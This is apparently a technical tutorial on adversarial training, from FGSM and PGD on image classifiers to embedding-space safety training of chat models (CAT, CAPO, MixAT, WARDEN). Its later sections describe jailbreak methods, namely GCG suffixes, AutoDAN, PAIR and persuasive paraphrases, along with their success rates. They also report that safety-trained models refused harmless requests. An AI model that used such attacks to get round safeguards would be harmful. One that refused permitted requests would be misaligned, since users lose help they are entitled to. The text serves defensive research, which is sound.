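The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make $g^\top\delta$ as large as possible within the radius $\epsilon$.

Under the max norm, each coordinate has its own limit, so all of them move the full distance uphill, as they did for the linear classifier:

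$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad\text{predicted gain } \epsilon\|g\|_1.$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under the Euclidean norm, the coordinates share a single budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches this limit when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad\text{predicted gain } \epsilon\|g\|_2.$$

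The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists this version as the Fast Gradient $L_2$ method. Sharpness-aware minimisation applies the same formula to the weights.

For a gradient of $(3,-4)$ and a radius of 0.1, the max-norm solution is the sign step $(0.1,-0.1)$, with a predicted gain of $0.3+0.4=0.7$. The gradient has Euclidean length 5, so the Euclidean solution is $(0.06,-0.08)$, with a predicted gain of $0.18+0.32=0.5$. The sign step gains more because the max norm allows a larger set of perturbations. The step ends at a corner of that set, about 0.14 from the centre and outside the Euclidean ball. With $n$ coordinates, a corner is $\sqrt n$ times the radius from the centre, or about 55 times for a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. The same $\epsilon$ therefore allows an attacker to make much larger changes under the max norm than under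 the Euclidean norm.

The Euclidean step, unlike the sign step, changes smoothly with the weights, so differentiating through it captures the attacker's response. Partly for this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks that add the scaled gradient or rotate the input slightly, but training on the resulting examples helped much less than training on FGSM examples. They suggested that such examples may be easier to resist. Their comparison changed both the strength of the attack and the outer gradient, so it doesn't show that differentiating through the attack is useless.

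### When one step is too long

The linear approximation leaves out curvature. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that in the example above the loss curves downwards in both coordinates, with a second derivative of $-70$ in each. The true gain from the sign step is then

$$0.7-\tfrac12\cdot 70\cdot(0.01+0.01)=0.$$

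The best perturbation is at about $(0.043,-0.057)$, well inside the allowed square, and raises the loss by 0.18. At a radius of 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.07 and the correction is only 0.007, so the single step is nearly right. The predicted gain shrinks in proportion to the radius, while the correction shrinks with the square of the radius.

Mądry and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, FGSM at small radii produced perturbations close to those of a longer search and was a reasonable attack to train against. At large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to the longer search. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions. This contradicts the premise of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are close to linear around an input. It also means that checking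 the linear approximation in random directions would make FGSM look more accurate than it is.

### Projected gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of several shorter steps. Under the max norm, it begins by drawing every coordinate of $\delta_0$ at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It then repeats

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y))\big)$$

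for $K$ steps of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ cuts any coordinate beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to that limit. In the Euclidean version, each step has length $\alpha$ along the gradient, and the projection rescales any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$.

With a constant gradient of $(3,-4)$, a radius of 0.1 and steps of 0.04, a search that starts at $(0.05,-0.02)$ moves to $(0.09,-0.06)$ and then to $(0.13,-0.10)$. The projection brings it back to $(0.10,-0.10)$, the same corner that FGSM reaches in one step. On the curved loss, the extra steps help. Starting from the centre with steps of 0.02, the search raises the loss by about 0.17 of a possible 0.18 after three steps. It then moves back and forth across the peak, and only a smaller step would bring it closer.

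The random start only partly fixes the problem in the earlier ReLU example, where a search from zero never moved. Half the time, the search starts on the positive side and reaches the maximum. Otherwise it starts on the negative side, where the gradient is still zero, and stays there.

The steps need to be short enough to follow the curve of the loss and numerous enough to reach the boundary. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR10 they used a radius of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and seven steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius. The loss levelled off after a few steps, but the later increases still affected accuracy. Their CIFAR10 classifier had an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

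No fixed number of steps suits every input. Liang and colleagues ran two standard attacks on CIFAR10 and ImageNet images for far more iterations than usual. The iteration that gave the best result varied from image to image and often came after the default stopping point. Adversarial training usually stops the attack far earlier than that, so the perturbation used in the outer step is often well short of the worst case.

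The radius matters as much as the search. If it is too small, training gives little protection against larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was robust up to its training radius of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. If the radius is too large, the perturbation can erase what the model needs to recognise. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label.

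Large radii also reduce accuracy on clean images well before that point. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used one-step training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they doubled the training radius from 2 to 4 brightness levels, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.5% on clean images and from 43.4% to 30.2% under attack at the training radius.

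### Catastrophic overfitting

A $K$-step search adds $K$ gradient calculations to every weight update, so researchers had good reason to try to make one step work. Wong and colleagues found that a single FGSM step works if it starts from a random perturbation and is slightly longer than the radius. Small changes to this method made it fail completely. The table shows their results on CIFAR10 at a radius of 8 brightness levels, tested against an attack with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts.

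| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from zero, step 8, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With the same modern learning schedule, PGD training was more than four points better than the best one-step recipe. Wong and colleagues called the recipe as effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training.

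This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero over one or two epochs (passes through the training data), even on the training images. This distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD declines gradually on test images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in a mid-sized network on CIFAR10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A defender who monitored only FGSM, the attack used in training, would have seen a sudden improvement. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been solving the inner problem well.

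The outer step lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM returns. Training can do this by making the model robust throughout the allowed set, or by bending the loss so that it is low at that point and peaks elsewhere, as in the curved example above. To measure the bending, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its allowed set. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in that set. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the slope nearby.

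The same collapse happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, so depth is not necessary for it. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so the filter-level explanation holds only for the small network.

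Detecting the collapse takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images and checked for a sudden drop in accuracy. If they found one, they could stop training and keep the last good model, but its clean accuracy was about 14 points lower than that of a successful run, as the table shows.

### Remedies for the collapse

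Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly the radius, which puts every perturbation at a corner of the allowed region, and a model could learn to resist only those corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving each ten-step PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. The model reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety could not explain the collapse.

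They proposed instead that a random start, followed by a step and a projection, makes the perturbation shorter on average, and that the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. With the recommended step of 10 brightness levels, the average length is the same as if every pixel moved by about 7. FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start did about as well, scoring 45.4% compared with 45.6% for the random-start method. FGSM with the full step of 8 scored 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping.

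Both shortcuts have limits. On CIFAR10, the random start raised the largest workable radius from 6 to 9 brightness levels, but at 10 the accuracy under attack was again zero. Longer training can bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began let even plain FGSM training recover, though it sometimes collapsed and recovered again.

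A more direct remedy is GradAlign, with which Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty for low gradient alignment:

$$\Omega(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the allowed set. This keeps the loss close to linear, so that one step remains a good search. FGSM training with the penalty did not collapse at radii up to 32 brightness levels or in runs of up to 200 epochs. It took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because the outer step has to differentiate a quantity that already contains gradients. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the image before the attack also prevents the collapse, without an explicit penalty, and attributes this to a more linear loss.

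Two-step PGD training also collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, though at larger radii than FGSM. On ImageNet, at a radius of 6 brightness levels, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs, whereas plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat that run with other random seeds. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still considered the mechanism behind the collapse inadequately explained.

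These experiments, from 2020 to 2024, used image classifiers, so they do not show whether language models collapse in the same way. They used the max norm, while embedding attacks may use a Euclidean step. Developers also often fine-tune a language model for only a few epochs, and the image models usually collapsed later than that. But the mechanism does not depend on pixels, since any model that trains against a short search could learn to defeat only that search. The same test would work for a language model. Developers would run a much longer attack on the embeddings of a training batch and check whether the loss rises far above its value under the short attack.

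### Recycling the gradients

Another way to save computation is to get more use out of each gradient calculation. A backward pass, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output to the input, can give the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, but standard PGD training discards the weight gradients from all the inner steps.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both. For each batch of images, their method computes the two gradients at the current weights and perturbation, then updates

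$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch before moving to the next, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of updates the same. Each new batch starts with the perturbation from the previous one. With $m=8$ on CIFAR10, training took about as long as ordinary training, and accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for seven-step PGD training.

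The method computes each new perturbation for weights that have already changed by the time the perturbation is ready. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, call this the stale gradient problem and expect it to be worse with large steps. The inherited perturbation is also an odd starting point, because it was computed for different images. Repeating batches also lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 91.5% at $m=2$ to 83.9% at $m=10$.

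On ImageNet at a radius of 4 brightness levels, two-step PGD training reached 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step attack and Free training reached 31.8%, but PGD training took more than three times as long. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that Free training can also suffer catastrophic overfitting at larger radii. Free training is still used for image models, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

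FreeLB, short for Free Large-Batch, adapts the idea to word embeddings. It holds the weights fixed during the search and saves the weight gradient at every point along the way. After $K$ gradient calculations, it makes one update with their average:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,E(x)+\delta_t,y).$$

The perturbation moves by Euclidean steps, with all the embeddings of a text treated as one long list of numbers, so tokens with steeper slopes change more. Zhu and colleagues also keep the same dropout pattern (the random choice of units to switch off during training) throughout the search, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network.

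FreeLB solves the stale gradient problem by holding the weights fixed, but its average includes gradients from the random start and the weak perturbations that follow it. In the one-weight example from the previous section, where the correct outer gradient is 0.5, FreeLB's average over four gradient calculations starting from zero is 0.27. PGD gets 0.44 by using three calculations to search and the fourth to update the weights. FreeLB therefore approximates the worst-case gradient less closely in this example, as it minimises the average loss over increasingly strong attacks rather than the worst-case loss. However, Zhu and colleagues report that on real language models, the largest increase in loss near an input was smaller after FreeLB training than after PGD training.

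FreeLB was designed mainly to improve ordinary accuracy rather than security. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, it raised the score of BERT, an early language model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa, a larger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. Despite its name, FreeLB still needs $K$ passes for every weight update, about as many as PGD. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry to a language-processing competition, FreeLB and a consistency penalty that takes less compute gave identical scores on a base-size model, and the team did not use FreeLB when training the large model.

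Later results on BERT were also less favourable. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, compared methods that took one or two inner steps. FreeLB raised the average score over five tasks, including reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, by 0.1 points, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it by 0.8. FreeLB helped more on AdvGLUE, which contains adversarially altered versions of GLUE tasks, raising BERT's average from 35.4 to 37.6.

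The perturbations from ordinary adversarial training raised the training loss more than those of any other method in the comparison, so a failed search doesn't explain the weak results. On the commonsense task, however, they changed BERT's internal representation of the text no more than random noise did, and mainly fooled the small classifier on top of it. Wu and colleagues changed the attacker's objective to also push the internal representation away from its original value. With the same limit of one or two steps, this gave an average gain of 2.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

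## Training against perturbed input embeddings

FreeLB and the methods before it perturbed word embeddings to make language models more accurate. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues used the same kind of perturbation to train chat models for safety. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), made several small models much harder to jailbreak with ordinary text, although the training data contained no jailbreak prompts. CAT also made some of the models refuse harmless requests.

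### What a perturbed embedding can represent

CAT searches over embeddings rather than tokens because the attacker can then follow the gradient, which takes far less computation. The result might be a harmful request in which each word's embedding has shifted slightly in a direction that makes the model more likely to answer. No typed prompt produces that input, because changing a token can only replace one row of the embedding table with another.

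Most real jailbreaks lie outside the region that CAT searches. A suffix attack adds tokens, while CAT only shifts the embeddings of tokens already in the request. Even swapping a single token usually moves its embedding farther than CAT allows. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 average lengths apart, and most of the CAT radii are between 0.05 and 0.1 average lengths. Only experiments can therefore show whether robustness to CAT's perturbations carries over to text attacks.

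### The inner attack and the three losses

Each safety example in CAT consists of a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta).$$

Every token has its own Euclidean ball, so the attacker can't spend the whole budget on one word, as it could in FreeLB. The search takes ten signed gradient steps,

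$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big),$$

and keeps each $\delta_i$ within the radius. For the two smallest models, Xhonneux and colleagues give the radius as 0.1 in their main text but 0.3 in their list of CAT settings.

This ten-step attacker uses sign steps, so treating its perturbation as a constant gives the exact outer gradient almost everywhere. The gradient computed this way may not be exact against a perfect attacker, because the attacker and the model have different losses.

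The outer problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\underbrace{-\tfrac12\log\pi_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward the refusal}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\Big].$$

The first average is taken over harmful requests and the second over ordinary conversations, with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

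The away term has no lower limit. Halving the probability of the harmful answer always lowers its logarithm by about 0.69, however unlikely that answer already is, so the optimiser can keep lowering this term at the expense of everything else. In Xhonneux and colleagues' early runs, the away term tended to dominate, and models that lowered it too far stopped answering ordinary requests. They added cut-offs that make each safety loss almost flat once it falls far enough. For most models, the away term flattens when the cross-entropy on the harmful answer reaches 5, and the toward term when the cross-entropy on the refusal drops to 0.5.

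They also tried $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid\cdot))$ as the away loss, which an earlier method had used. It approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so it can't keep decreasing without limit as the other loss could. But the trade-off between robustness and usefulness was considerably worse, and they could not find a setting that made the model robust and kept it at all useful.

### CAPO: a preference loss with a target

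Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), replaces the three terms with a preference loss. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self, $\pi_{\theta_0}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\Big(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

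$h_\theta$ measures how much the model under attack has shifted towards the refusal, relative to the original model without an attack. The loss is smallest when this shift equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 2 for $\beta=0.25$. Suppose that, before training, the attack lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 1 and raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 3. Then $h_\theta=-4$ and the loss is 36. To minimize the loss, training has to undo the whole effect of the attack and add a margin of 2. A larger margin raises the loss again.

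The frozen copy receives the clean request. Perturbing its input too made training unstable, possibly because its probabilities on the clean request are a sensible reference for how likely the refusal should be.

CAPO trains only on harmful requests, not ordinary conversations, so its loss protects helpfulness indirectly at best. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss prevents the model from refusing everything by keeping it close to the original model.

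### Results from 2024

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection, so each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. The GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) attack uses gradients to search for a suffix to add to the request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

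| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
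| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |

Robustness carried over to suffix attacks, which the training never included. It carried over less reliably to PAIR, against which CAT gave no gain on Phi-3-mini and a small one on Mistral. PAIR's rewritten requests can differ from the original in every token, so training near the original plausibly helps less. Such training can still work against PAIR, since CAPO got a perfect score on Phi-3-mini. The CAPO-trained Phi-3-mini also resisted a simple adaptive attack that had always succeeded against the original model.

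The perturbation was responsible for the gain. Training Gemma with the same preference loss but no attack reduced GCG's success by only 2.5 points. Training with a single attack step as long as the radius reduced it by 62.5 points, slightly more than training with ten steps, but accuracy on standard tests also fell slightly more. The one-step model was tested only against GCG, so this result doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting, which would show up under a longer embedding attack.

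An embedding attack with no radius limit drove the loss on the harmful answers to zero on every model, so the attacker still had a gradient to follow and the usual ten-step training had not simply hidden it. CAT therefore offers no protection against an attacker who can change the embeddings without limit.

Their most direct evidence for the transfer is a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. It supports using the embedding attack to compare settings for a single model, but provides little evidence about other models or attacks.

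Lowering $\beta$ raises the target margin, which makes the model more robust but less capable. As $\beta$ fell from 0.5 towards zero, the loss that GCG could reach on Gemma rose from 0.8 to 6.1, meaning that the suffixes worked less well. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, dropped from about 38% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

### Perturbing rewritten prompts

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, address the weakness against rewritten requests by combining discrete and continuous attacks. Their method first rewrites the harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase, for instance one that supplies an innocent-sounding purpose, and then perturbs the embeddings of the new text. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions, the attacker can choose from

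$$\mathcal N(x)=\bigcup_{x'\in R(x)}\big\{E(x')+\delta:\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i\big\}.$$

This set consists of many small regions around real jailbreak prompts, whereas CAT has one region around the plain request. The losses are unchanged.

In the main comparison, paraphrase attacks succeeded against the CAT model 25% of the time and never against the MixAT model. GCG suffix attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against both. A model trained on paraphrases alone resisted paraphrase attacks, but GCG succeeded against it 47.5% of the time. The continuous part of the training therefore seems to protect against suffixes, while the paraphrases seem to protect mainly against other paraphrases.

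Dékány and colleagues also count a defence as failing on a request if any attack in their suite succeeds, which is stricter than measuring each attack's success rate separately. By this measure, MixAT failed on fewer than 20% of requests, while earlier defences failed on more than 50%. Training on the two kinds of attack separately, without applying one on top of the other, gave much weaker protection.

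### Giving more weight to the hard examples

CAT and MixAT average the safety loss over the training examples, so a request that the attacker breaks easily counts no more than one that it can't break at all. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, proposed in May 2026 to let a second adversary choose the weights of the examples. Their method, WARDEN, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without altering the search for perturbations. With $\ell_\theta$ as the safety loss of the underlying method, the objective becomes

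$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P_n)\le\tau}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y,\hat y,\delta^*)\big]-\kappa\,D_f(Q\|P_n)\Big\},$$

where $\delta^*$ is still the worst perturbation for each request. $P_n$ gives all $n$ examples equal weight, and $Q$ is the adversary's reweighting. The f-divergence $D_f(Q\|P_n)=\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[f(Q/P_n)]$, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, measures how far the weights have moved from equality. The radius $\tau$ limits that distance, and the penalty $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable.

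The experiments use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for which $f(t)=t\log t$. The added maximisation then reduces to a problem with one unknown:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\tau+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

The worst-case weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. With a radius of 0.1 and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the adversary can raise the weight of the harder example from 50% to about 72% if $\kappa$ is small, which raises the average loss from 2 to 2.44. The penalty makes the worst-case weights unique, so by Danskin's theorem the defender can hold them fixed and take an ordinary gradient. Unlike $\delta^*$, these weights can be computed almost exactly at every step.

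Zhang and colleagues used 40 HarmBench requests and averaged attack success over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table compares their retrained versions of CAT and CAPO with the version of WARDEN that solves for $\lambda$ at every step. The last two columns give the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success without WARDEN | Attack success with WARDEN | Harmless answered without | Harmless answered with |
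|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest gain is on Mistral with CAPO. On Zephyr, the CAPO model became safer partly by refusing more than half of the harmless requests. The smaller gains over CAT are hard to tell from chance, because a CAT version of Llama 3 that others had released scored 1.25%, while the one Zhang and colleagues trained scored 6.25%. A variant of WARDEN that learns $\lambda$ during training lowered MixAT's rate from 1.25% to zero on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama 3.

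The strength of the reweighting needs careful control. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose at larger values. The success rate was 44.1% without reweighting, 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, and 36.9% when $\lambda$ was learned from a starting value of 5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't supply attacks that the base method never finds.

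### Why the robustness might carry over

Two theoretical papers simplify the problem to make the calculations manageable. Each prompt contains $N$ solved examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and one unsolved input $x_q$, and the model must predict $y_q$ from the examples. Every pair in a prompt satisfies $y=w^\top x$ for the same hidden vector $w$, which differs from prompt to prompt. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual non-linear function, and the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. An attack changes some of the examples to increase the squared error of the prediction.

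Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used this setting to study suffixes. Their attacker appends $M$ examples and perturbs each of them within a radius. For a model trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ perturbed examples and tested against $M_{\text{test}}$, the error is at most

$$O(d)+O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+O\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big),$$

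where $d$ is the length of each $x_i$. The last term depends only on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ once $N$ is fixed, so doubling the training suffix is enough to offset a test suffix four times as long.

They then trained five language models on real GCG suffixes, with no embedding perturbation. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with the ratio for all five models, but for other suffix attacks the correlation was often weak or absent. Many formulas that rise with the test length and fall with the training length would fit such data, so the correlation only loosely supports the square root. Longer training suffixes didn't help against PAIR. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 53% with training suffixes of 5 tokens and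 was 55% with 50.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, published in April 2026, took up the question of why embedding training protects against typed prompts. They added an embedding matrix $W$ to the linear transformer, so that the model sees $Wx_i$ instead of $x_i$. During training the attacker shifts each $Wx_i$ by at most $\epsilon$. At test time it shifts the last $M$ of the original $x_i$ by at most $\rho$. They prove that the test error is at most

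$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W$, the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius makes the first term smaller if $W$ stays the same.

Some transfer can be expected in this setting because shifting $x_i$ by $\delta$ shifts its embedding by $W\delta$, whose length is at most $\rho$ times the largest singular value of $W$. An embedding radius $\epsilon$ at least this large therefore covers every attack on the input. For the same coverage in a language model, the radius would have to be at least the distance from one token's embedding to another's, and CAT's radius is usually far too small for that.

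Even for the linear transformer, the theorem covers only training on a simpler upper bound of the adversarial loss, from a special starting point and with infinitesimal steps. $W$ is a result of the training and may change with the radius. Doubling $W$ has the same effect on the model's predictions as halving $\epsilon$, so training could offset a larger radius by scaling up $W$. Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings to prevent this kind of scaling. If $W$ stays fixed, a very large radius pushes every prediction towards zero. A model that always predicts zero has the same error under any attack, so the bound can't distinguish a robust model from one that ignores its input.

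The size of the effect is also uncertain. With a smallest singular value of 1 and a radius of 0.05, the term $\epsilon^4$ changes the denominator by less than one part in 100,000. The attacker in the theory only has to cause a wrong numerical prediction, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. Fu and Wang argue that the two problems are similar enough for the analysis to be informative, but the theorem doesn't prove that CAT makes a real language model robust.

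They tested this in practice by adding a penalty on the spread of the singular values, $0.5\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$, to the CAT loss, where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in usefulness. On Vicuna it rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older reference model also rose, from 37% to 65%. On Llama 3.1 that share fell from 46% to 30%. The weight on the safety loss also differed, at 0.5 for plain CAT and 0.1 with the penalty, and this difference alone could explain the gain in usefulness on Vicuna. Varying the strength of the penalty made no consistent difference, so these results add little support to the theory.

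### Over-refusal

The toward and away terms are computed only on harmful requests, so a model that refuses every request minimizes both. In CAT, only the utility term discourages this, and it acts mainly on prompts that resemble its own data. If the harmful requests share a style that the ordinary conversations lack, the model can lower all three losses by refusing anything in that style. A better inner search would not remove this over-refusal, because it does well on the training objective.

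The HarmBench requests tend to be blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands with the same grammar, such as a request for a story, and checked by hand which ones the models answered. The model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that uses GCG suffixes, answered only 42.5%. Phi-3-mini answered 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO, while the Gemma and Mistral models still answered all of them. When the harmful requests were rephrased politely, the R2D2 model complied with 12.5% of them, so its refusals evidently depended partly on grammar.

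Common tests of usefulness can miss refusals of harmless questions. Evaluators often run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, but safety training mostly affects behaviour inside the template. On ARC, a set of school science questions, evaluators compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so a model can score well on questions it would refuse to answer in a conversation. With the chat template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, refused 217 after CAT, although it had answered almost all the harmless commands.

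Scores near 100% on 40 simple commands are weak evidence that a model has stayed helpful, because harder tests show larger losses. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those using a word like "kill" in an innocent sense. In the comparison by Dékány and colleagues, the original model scored 98.8% on XSTest, the CAT model 50.8% and the MixAT model 74.0%. A model trained on paraphrases alone scored 94.0% but had little protection against suffixes. When Fu and Wang trained a later version of Mistral with CAT, the share of its answers that the judge preferred fell from 91% to 16%, even though they had loosened the cut-offs to preserve usefulness.

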